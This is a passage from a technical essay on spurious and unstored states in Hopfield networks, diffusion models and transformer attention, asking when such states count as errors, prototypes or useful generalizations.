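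Robins and McCallum worked with 32 units and found a clear difference between stored and spurious states, but the best cut-off varied from one network to another. Interference explains at least some of this variation. In a large network with 0.02 random patterns per unit, the ratio for a stored pattern is about 0.6. At 0.1 patterns per unit it falls to about 0.29, because interference weakens some units and strengthens others. A three-way blend in a lightly loaded network has a ratio of about 1/3. A cut-off of 0.4 would therefore work at 0.02 patterns per unit but reject genuine memories at 0.1.

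McAlister and colleagues trained classifiers on the whole profile, using networks of 256 units. Each network in their standard test learned 2,000 states, namely 100 noisy examples of each of 20 prototypes, where a prototype is the common form of a set of examples and was never itself stored. They collected spurious states by starting each network from 10,000 random points, and they tested the classifiers on networks that had played no part in the training. One classifier, whose results were typical of their experiments, scored as follows:

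| True class | Number tested | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 95.6% |
| Learned example | 300,000 | 74.1% |
| Spurious state | about 438,000 | 99.2% |

These figures overstate how reliably the classifier identifies prototypes. Prototypes are so rare that even a small error rate on the other classes produces many more false prototypes than real ones, and fewer than 5 per cent of the states labelled as prototypes were correctly labelled. Most of the mislabelled states were learned examples, which are unstable in this test and would be excluded if only settled states were considered. Of the 6,552 settled states labelled as prototypes, 2,869 (44 per cent) were genuine.

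In networks that stored 10, 20 or 30 unrelated patterns, the stored patterns were stable. The classifiers separated them from spurious states almost perfectly at 10 patterns, but the two kinds of profile became very similar near the limit of about 35 patterns for 256 units. Classifiers trained on networks with 10 prototypes also did markedly worse on networks with 20. The classifiers often confused stored patterns with prototypes, since both have flat profiles. A flat profile shows that the weights strongly support a state, but as with the reversal, a state can have that support without having been stored.

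### Unlearning, which needs no label

In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer, and separately Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison, proposed a correction that doesn't require knowing which states are spurious. The network starts from a random state and settles. The correction then applies the learning rule in reverse to whatever state results, subtracting a small amount $\varepsilon S_iS_j/N$ from each weight. Crick and Mitchison suggested that dreaming does something similar.

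Unlearning need not damage memories as much as blends, as the eight-unit network shows. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. If the network settles in M, the subtraction reduces the support for each unit of M by 0.175. Six of those units had support of only 0.125, so M is no longer stable. If the network settles in A, the reduction is the same, but every unit of A had support of 0.625 and keeps 0.45, so A remains stable. The narrow majorities that give M its steep profile also make it fragile, so unlearning affects M more than A without anyone having to measure their profiles.

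Too much unlearning still destroys memories. Four subtractions of that size from A alone would make it unstable, and nothing in the procedure shows when to stop. McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, points out that the right amount depends on how correlated the patterns are, which one usually can't know in advance. Unlearning after every new pattern helped at first, but performance fell as more patterns arrived. A version that stores a large block of patterns before unlearning can hold more of them, but their basins become so tiny that the memories, though stable, are almost impossible to reach from a damaged cue.

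McCallum's preferred method does the reverse. Before the network learns a new pattern, it settles from many random starts. The training program then teaches it those final states again along with the new pattern, using an error-correcting rule. This protected old memories even when McCallum removed every genuine memory from the final states, so that the network relearned only spurious ones.

Spurious states can contain a good deal of information about the memories. If a fresh eight-unit network stores M and two of the other blends, `++-+-+--` and `+-++--+-`, the majority vote of these three is Anna's pattern A, `++++----`. A is now a spurious state with a steep profile, while M is a stored pattern with a flat one. A user who still reads A as Anna would be right, although a detector of unstored states would flag it.

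### Whether the network detects its own error

A difference between good and bad states meets Bickhard's demand only if something in the system acts on it. In the experiments of McAlister and colleagues, a separate program reads the profile and the Hopfield network carries on as before. The observer, rather than the system, therefore discovers the error, if it is one, and the demand is not met.

It would not take much to change that. Each unit already has its own value and input, which are enough to calculate its support locally. The network lacks a part that compares the best supported units with the worst, and McAlister and colleagues suggest that a competitive circuit could do this without a full sort. Someone outside the network would still have to set the cut-off, using states whose history they know, just as the designers of the salt-and-sugar network chose the connections of its error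 units. But where a detector's settings came from matters less than whether the detector is part of the system and affects what the system does.

McCallum's work comes closest. In a later version of the method, the training program uses the energy ratio to choose which states to relearn, so the sign does change the weights, and the network can then store about 0.3 patterns per unit. Whether the system detects anything depends on whether the training program counts as part of it. It presumably would in an animal that consolidated its memories this way during sleep.

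Even a built-in detector would compare the state only with the weights, not with the person in the photograph. A reliable sign that the final state was never stored therefore reveals an error if the target is a stored pattern, but gives only a reason for doubt if the target is the person. A robot that looks again whenever the profile is steep would catch X, with its false beard, but it would also discard a state from which a nearest-pattern reader could have named Anna correctly. When damage to Boris's photograph sends the network to A, the profile is flat, so the robot would greet him as Anna without looking again.

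## Unstored states that match a category or a new example

A stable state that nobody stored can be more accurate than any stored pattern. Suppose a faulty camera takes three photographs of Anna, each with an error at a different unit, and a programmer stores all three in an empty eight-unit network. The programmer never stores Anna's clean pattern, A.

```
unit           1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
photograph 1   +  +  +  +  -  -  -  +
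photograph 2   +  +  +  +  -  -  +  -
photograph 3   +  +  +  +  -  +  -  -
majority (A)   +  +  +  +  -  -  -  -
```

Each of the last three units is correct in two photographs and wrong in one, and the Hebbian rule adds the contributions of all three photographs to the weights. Units 1 to 5 are correct in every photograph, so the weights between them are 3/8 in size, as if the network had stored A three times. A weight between one of these units and one of the last three is only 1/8 in size, because the contribution from one photograph has the opposite sign to the other two. The weights among the last three units work against A, but the input from the first five units is stronger. In state A, units 1 to 5 receive inputs of size 15/8 and units 6 to 8 receive inputs of size 3/8, all with the same signs as the units' current values.

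A is therefore a settled state, but none of the photographs is. In photograph 1, unit 8 has the wrong value and an input that opposes it, so it flips, and the network reaches A in any update order. The other two photographs also turn into A, and the only other settled state is A's reversal. The network can't recall any of the photographs it stored, but it produces A, which is a better picture of Anna than any of them.

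Without the third photograph, the network stores only photographs 1 and 2, and units 7 and 8 have no majority. Both photographs are then stable, and A is not.

Three other photographs, with errors at units 1, 2 and 3, would give different weights but the same attractor, so the attractor depends on Anna's appearance rather than on which photographs were used. But the vote can't remove an error that every photograph shares, such as one caused by a scratched lens.

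### When two memories merge

Hopfield saw the merger in his 100-unit network while testing how close two memories can be. He stored seven random memories and an eighth that differed from one of them at only 30, 20 or 10 units. Two random memories would differ at about 50.

We can estimate the effect for plus-or-minus units. When the network is in one of the two similar memories, the other memory reinforces that state at units where the two agree and opposes it where they differ. If they differ at 10 units, their overlap is 0.8, so the signal at those units is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The six unrelated memories add interference with a typical size of about 0.24.

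| Units at which the memories differ | Signal at those units | Units expected to flip at first | What Hopfield found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Both memories usually stable |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1 | Minima usually distinct, but displaced |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Minima often fused |

Hopfield's 1-and-0 units are noisier, so he would have seen somewhat more flips. Each flip at a disputed unit moves the state towards the other memory. This weakens the signal at the remaining disputed units, so two flips can lead to a merger.

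If the two memories are Anna and her sister, the fused state correctly describes what the sisters have in common. At the ten units where they differ, there is no majority, so the unrelated memories largely decide the outcome. Those units describe either sister about as well as random guesses would.

Hopfield also described a way to store part of a new memory and let the network supply the rest. This works when certain units tend to go together across the existing memories. If the programmer stores only the upper half of Dora's face, the network can form a stable state that adds the lower half that usually goes with similar upper halves. The result is a reasonable guess for a typical person with Dora's eyes, but the lower half of Dora's actual face may be different.

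### How many examples a prototype needs

Gorman, Robins and Knott (2017), in *Hopfield networks as a model of prototype-based category learning*, showed that Hopfield networks can form strong attractors at prototypes, the common forms of their stored examples, without being trained on the prototypes. They suggested that some of the states engineers had been trying to discard contain useful information about categories.

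McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, worked out how strong such an attractor should be. Suppose that each example is a copy of one hidden form, with every unit flipped independently with probability $q$. For any two units, an example supports the hidden form if both units are right or both are wrong, and opposes it if only one is wrong. The average contribution is

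$$(1-q)^2 + q^2 - 2q(1-q) = (1-2q)^2,$$

so $n$ examples strengthen the hidden form as much as $n(1-2q)^2$ clean copies would. With an error rate of 0.1, each example is worth 0.64 of a clean copy. With an error rate of 0.3 it is worth only 0.16, and it takes about six examples to equal one clean copy.

The examples become unstable as their number grows. In a large network with $n$ examples and an error rate of $q$, the other examples push an example's errors towards the hidden form with an average strength of $(n-1)(1-2q)^3$, while the example supports its own errors with a strength of 1. The push first exceeds the support at three examples when the error rate is 0.1, and at 17 when it is 0.3.

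These formulas assume that the examples' errors average out, which requires more examples than the clean-copy figures suggest. With an error rate of 0.3, the majority value is wrong at about 13 per cent of the units for seven examples and at fewer than 2 per cent for 25. A network that stores only a few examples can therefore have a strong attractor that represents the category poorly, even though it fits those examples well.

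In one experiment, McAlister and colleagues stored examples of a hidden form and up to 1,000 unrelated random states in a network of 250 units. They then started the network from noisy copies of the hidden form and recorded where it settled. With 1,000 unrelated states and few examples, the most common final state was far from the hidden form even at an error rate of 0.15. As they added examples, the distance fell almost to zero, and the share of runs that ended in the same state rose towards 100 per cent.

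Storing 1,000 random states in a network of 250 units produces interference with a typical size of 2. The signal must be about 2.7 times that size for the prototype to have no more than about one wrong unit in 280. By the formula of McAlister and colleagues, this requires 11 examples at an error rate of 0.15 and 34 at 0.3. They say their experiments fell short of the theory in some respects because the networks were small and the numbers of examples were limited.

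But more examples don't always help. McAlister and colleagues also stored several categories at once. With 0.05 categories per unit, the attractors were extremely close to the hidden forms even when the examples were very noisy. Near 0.138 categories per unit, the usual limit for ordinary memories, the network needed many examples, and its attractors still differed noticeably from the hidden forms at error rates of 0.3 or more. With 0.5 categories per unit, it formed no prototypes, however many examples it stored. This is because adding an example to every category strengthens each prototype and the interference from the other prototypes in the same proportion. When the other stored states are unrelated and random, extra examples strengthen only the prototype.

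This helps explain why a prototype differs from M, the blend of Anna, Boris and Carla, although both are majority votes. M's three patterns have no overlap with one another and remain stable alongside it. Anna's three photographs overlap by 1/2 with one another, and their majority replaces them as the stable state.

### New combinations of shared features

A prototype contains only what its examples have in common, but some networks also settle on combinations that no example had. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Bao Pham's doctoral thesis, reports a 2025 finding by Kalaj and colleagues that overloading a network need not destroy its memories if the stored patterns share an underlying structure. The network can still retrieve those patterns, and new attractors can form near unstored examples from the same source.

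A simple case shows how shared structure could have this effect. Suppose each pattern in a large network is a majority vote of three features chosen from ten, and each feature can appear as it is or reversed. If a pattern and its reversal count as one, there are 480 such patterns. Suppose the network stores 479 of them, leaving one out.

Some patterns combine two features with the same sign and others combine them with opposite signs, so the contributions to the weights that link different features almost entirely cancel. Contributions that link a feature to itself always add up. The weights are therefore close to those of a network that stored each of the ten features 36 times, although none of the 479 patterns is a single feature. A network that stores ten features also has stable blends of any three, and the missing pattern is one of those blends. Its least supported units receive an input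 of 17.5, which would be 18.5 if the network had stored the pattern too.

These blends are mathematically the same as the spurious mixtures of Anna, Boris and Carla, but the patterns describe different things. No real person is a majority vote of three others, but a real face may well combine one family's nose with another's chin. A blend that the network never stored can match a real person it has not been trained on, but only if the features combine freely in the world.

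### From copies to new images

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to the training images, from a trace to enough to hide the image completely, and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the noise at every level. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it, and repeats this many times until a clean image remains. One can read this as recall, in which the initial noise is the cue, the training images are the stored patterns, and the finished image is the final state.

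The comparison would be exact in the idealised case where the estimates were perfect for a finite set of training images. Generation would then be a noisy descent on the energy of a modern Hopfield network that stores those images. Two images share a single minimum, halfway between them, when the standard deviation of the noise is more than half the distance between them. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) uses such a minimum as its first example of a spurious state.

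By the end of the process, however, hardly any noise remains, and two distinct training images have separate minima. A perfect model would therefore only copy its training images, as Pham's thesis also points out. The new images that real models produce depend on how their estimates differ from the perfect model's, so the idealised theory can suggest what to look for but can't show that spurious states occur in practice.

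To find out, Pham and colleagues trained separate models on increasing amounts of data and generated a large set of images from each. They sorted the generated images into three classes by looking for near-duplicates:

- A memorized image has a near-duplicate in the training set.
- A spurious image has a near-duplicate among the other generated images but none in the training set.
- A generalized image has no near-duplicate in either set.

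The second test detects attractors indirectly. If many different starting points lead to the same image, that image probably has a basin of attraction, and if it isn't in the training set, it is an unstored attractor.

The thesis reports experiments on four datasets, with 38 models for each. The training sets ranged from two images to the whole dataset, and the generated sets were four times as large as the training sets.

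| Dataset | Contents | Size of the full training set | Training sizes over which copying declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 4,000 to 32,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 60,000 | 4,000 to 16,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 2,000 to 16,000 |
| LSUN-Church | Churches | 126,227 | 2,000 to 16,000 |

On all four datasets, models went from producing mostly copies to producing mostly new images as the training set grew. Spurious images were most common in between, though never very common. On CIFAR-10 they peaked at about 4 per cent of the generated images, at a training size of 5,862. A smaller model, which could memorize less, peaked at 2,568.

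The boundaries between the classes depend partly on judgement, because Pham chose the cut-offs for a near-duplicate by inspecting graphs and sample images. Increasing the generated set from four to eight times the size of the training set raised the peak for CIFAR-10 from 4 to about 6 per cent, probably because some images that had counted as new were attractors whose duplicates had not yet appeared.

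A second measurement supports the classification without counting duplicates. Pham and colleagues added noise to a generated image and checked how much the model could remove while still returning to the same image. Memorized images generally had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones. Generalized images, the most original of the three, had almost no basins and so were the least like attractors. They seem to lie on a nearly flat region of low energy, where slightly different starting points lead to slightly different images.

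One of the spurious images, which the model produced repeatedly, is a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set has many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. Pham and colleagues warn against assuming that the single-sleeved shirt is a mixture of these two kinds, since they define a spurious state by its basin and leave open how the model constructs it. According to the thesis, spurious states mark the start of generalization but have not been shown to cause it.

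Its chapter on text comes closer to testing recall of new examples. Diffusion models try to restore sentences in which some words have been replaced at random. Models with little training data restored their training sentences but failed on new ones. As the training set grew, they got worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring new ones, until they restored both at about the same rate. This happened in models with about 24 million, 135 million and 384 million parameters, though the larger models needed more data to reach that point.

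### Error relative to an episode, a category or a distribution

Pham and colleagues describe a new image as both an unsuccessful attempt at recall and a desirable result. These descriptions are compatible if they concern different targets, where a target is what someone is using the state to represent on that occasion. The target could be an episode (a particular item that the network stored), a category (what its members typically have in common), or a distribution (the whole range of items that can occur and how often each kind does).

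| Result | As a record of one stored item | As a typical member | As a sample from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from three damaged photographs of Anna | Wrong at one unit, whichever photograph it is | Right | Impossible, if the camera always makes an error |
| A copy of a training image | Right, if it is the requested image | Right only if that image is typical | Possible, but the model may produce it too often |
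| The one-sleeved shirt | Wrong | Wrong, since shirts have two sleeves or none | Depends on whether such shirts exist |
| A new image with no duplicate | Wrong | May be unusual | Right if real items look like this |

The top row shows that even representing a category and representing a distribution can conflict. If every photograph from the faulty camera has exactly one error, the clean pattern A is the best picture of Anna, but the camera could never produce it. A model that always returned a perfect prototype would represent the category well but misrepresent how much its members vary.

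Pham and colleagues illustrated the third target with a toy model trained on points on a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced them; with nine, it formed some new attractors; and with 1,000, it generated points all around the circle. A generated point on the circle fits the distribution even if it matches no training point. The average of two training points 40 degrees apart lies at 94 per cent of the circle's radius, so it matches neither the training points nor the circle exactly.

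To misrepresent its target, a state also needs a content, and some rules for content treat prototypes differently from stored patterns. Covariation gives A the content "Anna", because photographs of Anna are its most likely cause. It gives A no content specific to photograph 1, since photographs 2 and 3 lead to A just as reliably. Function theories can assign the same content if a robot learns to greet Anna whenever it reaches A. The robot's success would depend on whether Anna is there, regardless of whether anyone had stored A.

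A can still be false if someone uses it as a copy of a particular photograph. Suppose an archivist wants to retrieve photograph 2 and a program displays A under that label. The display is wrong at unit 7, so it misrepresents the photograph, even though it is an accurate picture of Anna.

### Whether any failure can count as a success

One worry is that if a result can be wrong about one target and right about another, someone can defend any result by choosing the target afterwards. When the damaged cue of Anna ends in the blend X, which describes her with a beard and no glasses, a defender can say that the target was the common form of A and the reversals of B and C. X fits that target perfectly. Someone could even define the target as "whatever state the network reaches", and then no run could fail.

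The worry is justified if the only evidence for a target is the result itself. It doesn't show that targets are arbitrary, since one can usually find out before the run what the result will be used for. For example, an archive that returns files to their owners has to retrieve the particular item, while a door that opens for Anna only has to recognise her.

A system's training is less clear evidence of its target. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* notes that a generative model that perfectly reproduced its training set would, in a narrow sense, have solved the problem it was trained on. If the training objective alone determined the target, every new image would be an error. But developers also choose which models to keep. If they choose a model because it produces varied, new images, that history of selection is evidence that the target is the distribution. The history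 of a Hopfield network built to restore damaged files gives much less support for that conclusion.

Held-out examples, which come from the same source as the stored items but were never stored themselves, provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose the faulty camera takes more photographs of Anna, each with one randomly placed error. They will differ from A at one unit, from a stored photograph at 1.75 units on average, and from X at 2.5. So A fits the new photographs better than any of the stored ones do, and X fits them worse. Recovering unseen sentences is the same kind of evidence on a larger scale.

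Such a test shows which targets a state would fit but doesn't identify the target it had. If the archivist asked for photograph 2, A is the wrong picture, even though it fits new photographs of Anna very well. To call an unstored state correct, one needs a good fit to the category or distribution and an independent reason to think that this was the target, and the defender of X has neither.

The one-sleeved shirt is harder to judge. Pham and colleagues treat states like it as early signs of generalization, but that claim concerns when the states appear, not whether they are accurate. The thesis also suggests treating a rise in their number as a warning that a model may be memorizing its data. If the model is meant to produce realistic examples of the clothes in the dataset, one could search for one-sleeved shirts among similar images that it never saw. Finding none in a large collection would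 be good evidence of an error. Even if such shirts exist, a model that keeps producing the same one probably produces it more often than it occurs. Neither finding would count against the model if a fashion designer had asked it for shirts that nobody has made yet.

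## Averaged patterns in modern Hopfield networks and attention

Each unit of the 1982 model has only two possible values, so the blend M doesn't record whether its three patterns agreed at a unit or split two to one. Later networks first adopted sharper energy functions, which made blends like M unstable, and then units with continuous values, which allowed a network to settle in the actual average of several patterns. The intermediate values in such an average could record how much the patterns differ, or how much doubt remains about which pattern the cue came from.

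### Sharper energies

To find the inner product of two states, multiply their values unit by unit and add up the results. It equals the overlap times $N$, so it is 8 for A with itself and 4 for A with M. In the original network, the energy depends on the squares of the inner products between the state and the stored patterns. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function $F$:

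$$E = -\sum_\mu F(x_\mu \cdot s),$$

where $x_\mu$ is stored pattern $\mu$ and $s$ is the current state. Each unit in turn takes whichever value gives the lower energy. They used higher powers for $F$, and in 2017 Mete Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential.

A steeper function makes one large inner product count for more than several moderate ones. Here is the sum (the energy without its minus sign) for A, for M, and for M after unit 2 flips, which moves it towards C:

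| $F(z)$ | A | M | M with unit 2 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z^2$ | 64 | 48 | 44 |
| $z^3$ | 512 | 192 | 232 |
| $z^4$ | 4,096 | 768 | 1,328 |
| $e^z$ | 2,983 | 164 | 418 |

The flip would lower the sum with squares, so M is stable, but it raises the sum with any of the other functions, and the network leaves M. With the exponential, only A, B and C are settled out of the network's 256 states. The eight blends are no longer settled. Neither are the three reversals, because the exponential of −8 is far smaller than the exponential of +8. The damaged cue `++++---+` now returns to A in any update order.

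Sharper energies also reduce interference. In the tutorial by Krotov and colleagues, the typical size of the interference, relative to the signal, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(2n-3)!!\;p}{N^{\,n-1}}}$$

for the power $n$, where the double exclamation mark means the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. For squares this is the familiar $\sqrt{p/N}$. With 100 patterns in 100 units, it is 1 for squares, 0.17 for cubes and 0.04 for fourth powers. The number of patterns a network can hold grows in proportion to $N^{n-1}$, and with the exponential it reaches $2^{N/2}$. At that last load, however, the basins of attraction shrink to nothing, so the patterns are stable but a damaged cue won't lead to them.

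### The softmax update

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential energy to units that can take any value. Their network updates all its units together:

$$s^{\text{new}} = \sum_\mu a_\mu x_\mu, \qquad a_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot s}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\, x_\nu \cdot s}}.$$

The formula for the weights $a_\mu$ is called softmax. It turns the inner products into positive numbers that add up to 1, with larger weights for patterns that resemble the current state. The new state is therefore always a weighted average of the stored patterns. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. At $\beta = 0$ every pattern has the same weight, and as $\beta$ grows the best match takes nearly all of it. The update never raises the energy

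$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_\mu e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s\cdot s + \text{constant},$$

whose second term stops the values of the units from growing without limit.

The damaged cue has inner products of 6, −2 and −2 with A, B and C. At $\beta = 1$, one update gives A a weight of 0.9993. The update fully corrects the wrong value at unit 8, because all three patterns have −1 there and so does any weighted average of them. If the cue is A with every sign reversed, the inner products are −8, 0 and 0, and the network moves to a point almost exactly halfway between B and C. Even a tiny change that favours one of them then sends the network to that pattern.

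Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish settled states by how many patterns they average. If a pattern is well separated from the others, meaning that its inner product with itself is much larger than with any of them, the network has a settled state very close to it. If several patterns resemble one another but not the rest, the network can settle near the average of that group, in what they call a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, the network settles near the average of all the stored patterns.

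### When the average attracts

The equal average of A, B and C is

$$\left(1,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ -\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ -\tfrac13,\ -\tfrac13,\ -1\right).$$

The average of the patterns has the same signs as M, but its magnitudes also show which units have the same sign in every pattern. It is a fixed point at every $\beta$ because it has the same inner product with each pattern, so the update weights them equally and returns the same average. Koulischer, Goemaere and colleagues proved this in *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) for any set of patterns that have the same norm and are equally far apart.

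Whether the average attracts nearby states depends on $\beta$. Suppose the state is a weighted average of the three patterns, with weight $a_A$ on A. The patterns are orthogonal and each has a squared length of 8, so the state's inner product with A is $8a_A$, and the next weight on A is proportional to $e^{8\beta a_A}$. If $a_A$ is slightly above 1/3 and the other two weights are slightly and equally below it, one update multiplies their differences from 1/3 by $8\beta/3$. With repeated updates, these differences shrink to zero if $\beta$ is below 3/8 and grow if it is above 3/8.

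| $\beta$ | Multiplier for a small tilt | Weight on A one update after the damaged cue | Weight on A once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Koulischer and colleagues describe a single critical value of $\beta$ at which the average stops attracting and minima appear near the individual patterns. With three patterns, however, their equation has two solutions. The individual minima appear at about $\beta = 0.343$, while the average keeps attracting until $\beta = 0.375$. Between those values, the cue determines which kind of state the network reaches. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) shows new minima arising in a similar way for three patterns in a plane. As $\beta$ rises, each minimum appears together with an unstable point, at some distance from the existing attractor.

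The threshold also depends on how similar the patterns are. Koulischer and colleagues replace $\beta$ with an effective value, $\beta$ times the patterns' squared length times $(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between any two patterns. Any two of Anna's three faulty photographs have an overlap of 1/2. This halves the effective value, so their average is an attractor up to $\beta = 3/4$.

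Suppose a network stores those three photographs and the clean patterns of Boris and Carla. At $\beta = 0.6$, the network settles close to the average of the photographs if it starts from any of them, and in a state with about 95 per cent of its weight on Boris if it starts from his pattern. At $\beta = 2$ it recalls each photograph separately. So $\beta$ determines whether the network retrieves a particular picture of Anna or what her pictures have in common. Koulischer and colleagues found a similar transition with real images. They stored 25, 50 or 100 handwritten digits and started the network from noisy copies, and the number of different minima it reached rose with $\beta$.

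### False memory, summary or doubt

The equal average of A, B and C is wrong as a record of one stored pattern, but it is an exact summary of the three people and a better one than M. If +1 at unit 2 means "has curly hair", the value 1/3 means that two of the three people have curly hair, because a value $v$ corresponds to a proportion of $(1+v)/2$. The average of Anna's photographs is also a useful summary. Its signs give her clean pattern, which was never stored, and the values of −1/3 at the last three units show where the photographs disagree.

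The same numbers could instead represent uncertainty about one person. The value 1/3 at unit 2 would then mean that the person in the photograph has curly hair with a probability of two thirds. Changing the cue can distinguish the two readings, because a clearer photograph of Anna should reduce the uncertainty but does not change how many of the three people have curly hair.

After one update, the network passes this test. Suppose again that damage flips each unit independently with probability $q$, and that all three people are equally likely. If

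$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-q}{q},$$

the softmax weights are exactly the probabilities that the cue came from A, B and C. A $\beta$ of 0.25 corresponds to very heavy damage, with $q$ about 0.38, and the damaged cue is then 79 per cent likely to be Anna.

Further updates make the answer worse. At $\beta = 0.25$ the network ends with a weight of one third on each person, whatever the cue. By the covariation rule, a state that every cue produces can't represent who is in the photograph, so this average can at most be a summary of the group. Above the threshold, further updates instead exaggerate small differences. At $\beta = 0.5$, a state with weights of 40 per cent on Anna and 30 per cent on each of the others ends with 95 per cent on Anna. A cue that fits all three equally should give the equal average, but at that $\beta$ the slightest disturbance would drive the network away from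 it.

Different pairs of patterns can also have the same average. If a network stores Anna's and Boris's patterns along with their reversals, the average of either pattern and its reversal is zero at every unit, so a reader who sees only zeros can't tell which pair was averaged. This problem doesn't arise when the network stores only A, B and C, because the inner product of the state with each pattern gives that pattern's weight.

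### Unstored averages beside exact recall

With the softmax energy, the average of A, B and C is a minimum alongside those near the single patterns only for $\beta$ between about 0.343 and 0.375. Even there recall is inexact, since the minimum near A has at most about 81 per cent of its weight on A. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, found an energy that allows exact recall and still has minima at averages. It is named after a function that statisticians use to estimate how densely data points lie in a region:

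$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\varepsilon + \sum_\mu \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert s - x_\mu\rVert^2\right)\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the energy finite. A stored pattern affects the energy only within a distance of $\sqrt{2/\beta}$. Within reach of several patterns, the state moves towards their average. If the average is itself within reach of exactly those patterns, it is a minimum.

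A, B and C are 4 apart. With a reach of 3 (a $\beta$ of 2/9), each is beyond the reach of the others, so each is an exact minimum. The midpoint of any pair lies 2 from both members and about 3.5 from the third pattern, so the three midpoints are also minima. The average of all three lies about 2.3 from each and is the seventh minimum. At the same $\beta$, the softmax energy has only one minimum, at the equal average. The averages in this example also have lower energy than the stored patterns, so low energy would be a misleading sign of a stored pattern.

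Hoover and colleagues proved that a network with the new energy can recall exponentially many random patterns exactly, with high probability, and still have such additional minima, which they call emergent memories. In simulations with patterns spread through a cube, the network under some settings had orders of magnitude more emergent memories than stored patterns and could still recall over 60 per cent of the stored patterns.

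Hoover and colleagues also contrast these states with spurious memories in classical networks, which they say start appearing when the network is over capacity. That is true of some spurious states, but the eight-unit network recalls A, B and C exactly and still has eight blends, and large classical networks lose their three-way blends as the load increases. Exact recall alongside unstored minima is therefore less novel than they suggest. Their contribution is an energy that allows both at a very large scale, with unstored minima that are genuine averages at predictable locations. An unstored state in such a network is therefore not evidence that the network is over capacity.

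The experiments on accuracy are encouraging but limited. Hoover and colleagues drew stored points from a known distribution and measured how probable the resulting minima were under it. The new energy's minima were about as probable as the softmax energy's, and there were far more distinct ones, whereas 500 softmax runs could end in only about ten. They then stored 40 small photographs as codes from an image-compression network. All 40 remained recoverable, and the emergent memories decoded into plausible new images, though many were blurry. Averages of the raw pixels would have looked less like new images, because the compression network arranges its codes so that the average of two often decodes into something recognisable.

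Hoover and colleagues compare emergent memories to hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. They define a hallucination as a minimum that looks meaningful but matches no stored fact. Such a minimum is a retrieval failure, but what it represents could still be true. For example, the average of a child's stored heights at ages six and eight is probably close to her height at seven, even though nobody recorded it.

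The energy also has no effect on a state beyond the reach of every pattern. If the reach is 3, a network cued with the reversal of A would end in that same state, because the reversal is at distance 4 from both B and C and further from A.

### Attention as one retrieval step

The softmax update has attracted so much interest because, as Ramsauer and colleagues showed, it has the same form as attention, the central operation of transformers, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, a vector represents each word or piece of a word. Attention multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to produce queries, keys and values, and computes

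$$\text{output} = \sum_\mu a_\mu v_\mu, \qquad a_\mu \propto e^{\,q\cdot k_\mu/\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The query $q$ plays the part of the cue, the keys $k_\mu$ are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$. When keys and values coincide, this is exactly one Hopfield update. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) obtains that case by setting the learned matrices to the identity, so that they change nothing.

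The patterns usually come from the model's input text, so the memory changes with every input and lasts only as long as its context. The learned matrices determine which comparisons the model makes.

With separate keys and values, the model can match one thing and return another. Suppose the keys are A, B and C, the values are the three people's heights (160, 180 and 190 cm), and the weights are those of the damaged cue at $\beta = 0.25$. The output is about 165 cm, a sensible estimate given the uncertainty. If the values are telephone numbers, the same weights produce a number that probably belongs to nobody. Both outputs are averages that nobody stored, so whether averaging leads to error depends on what the values encode.

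When the values are separate from the keys, the output generally can't be fed back in as the next query. For example, if the keys are faces and the values are heights, a retrieved height can't be used to look up a face. The process therefore has no state to settle into. A transformer applies attention again in its next layer, but with different matrices. It also adds each layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives the sum of the cue and the retrieved average.

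Ramsauer and colleagues measured how widely the attention units, or heads, of BERT, a 2018 language model, spread their weights. For each head, they counted the fewest weights that add up to 0.90. Many heads in the early layers averaged over more than half of the text. Heads in the middle layers often averaged over a very small or a fairly large part of it, and those in the last layers over a medium-sized part. They describe the heads as being in metastable states, but the count measures weights after only one update. At $\beta = 0.25$, the damaged cue needs all three weights to reach 0.90, as would the quite different state in which the network settles. The results are good evidence that transformers average, but not that they have reached fixed points.

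### One step compared with settling

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that when patterns are well separated, a single update lands extremely close to the fixed point, as it does for A at $\beta = 1$, so the distinction matters little. When the two states differ, judging which is the better answer requires a task with a known right answer.

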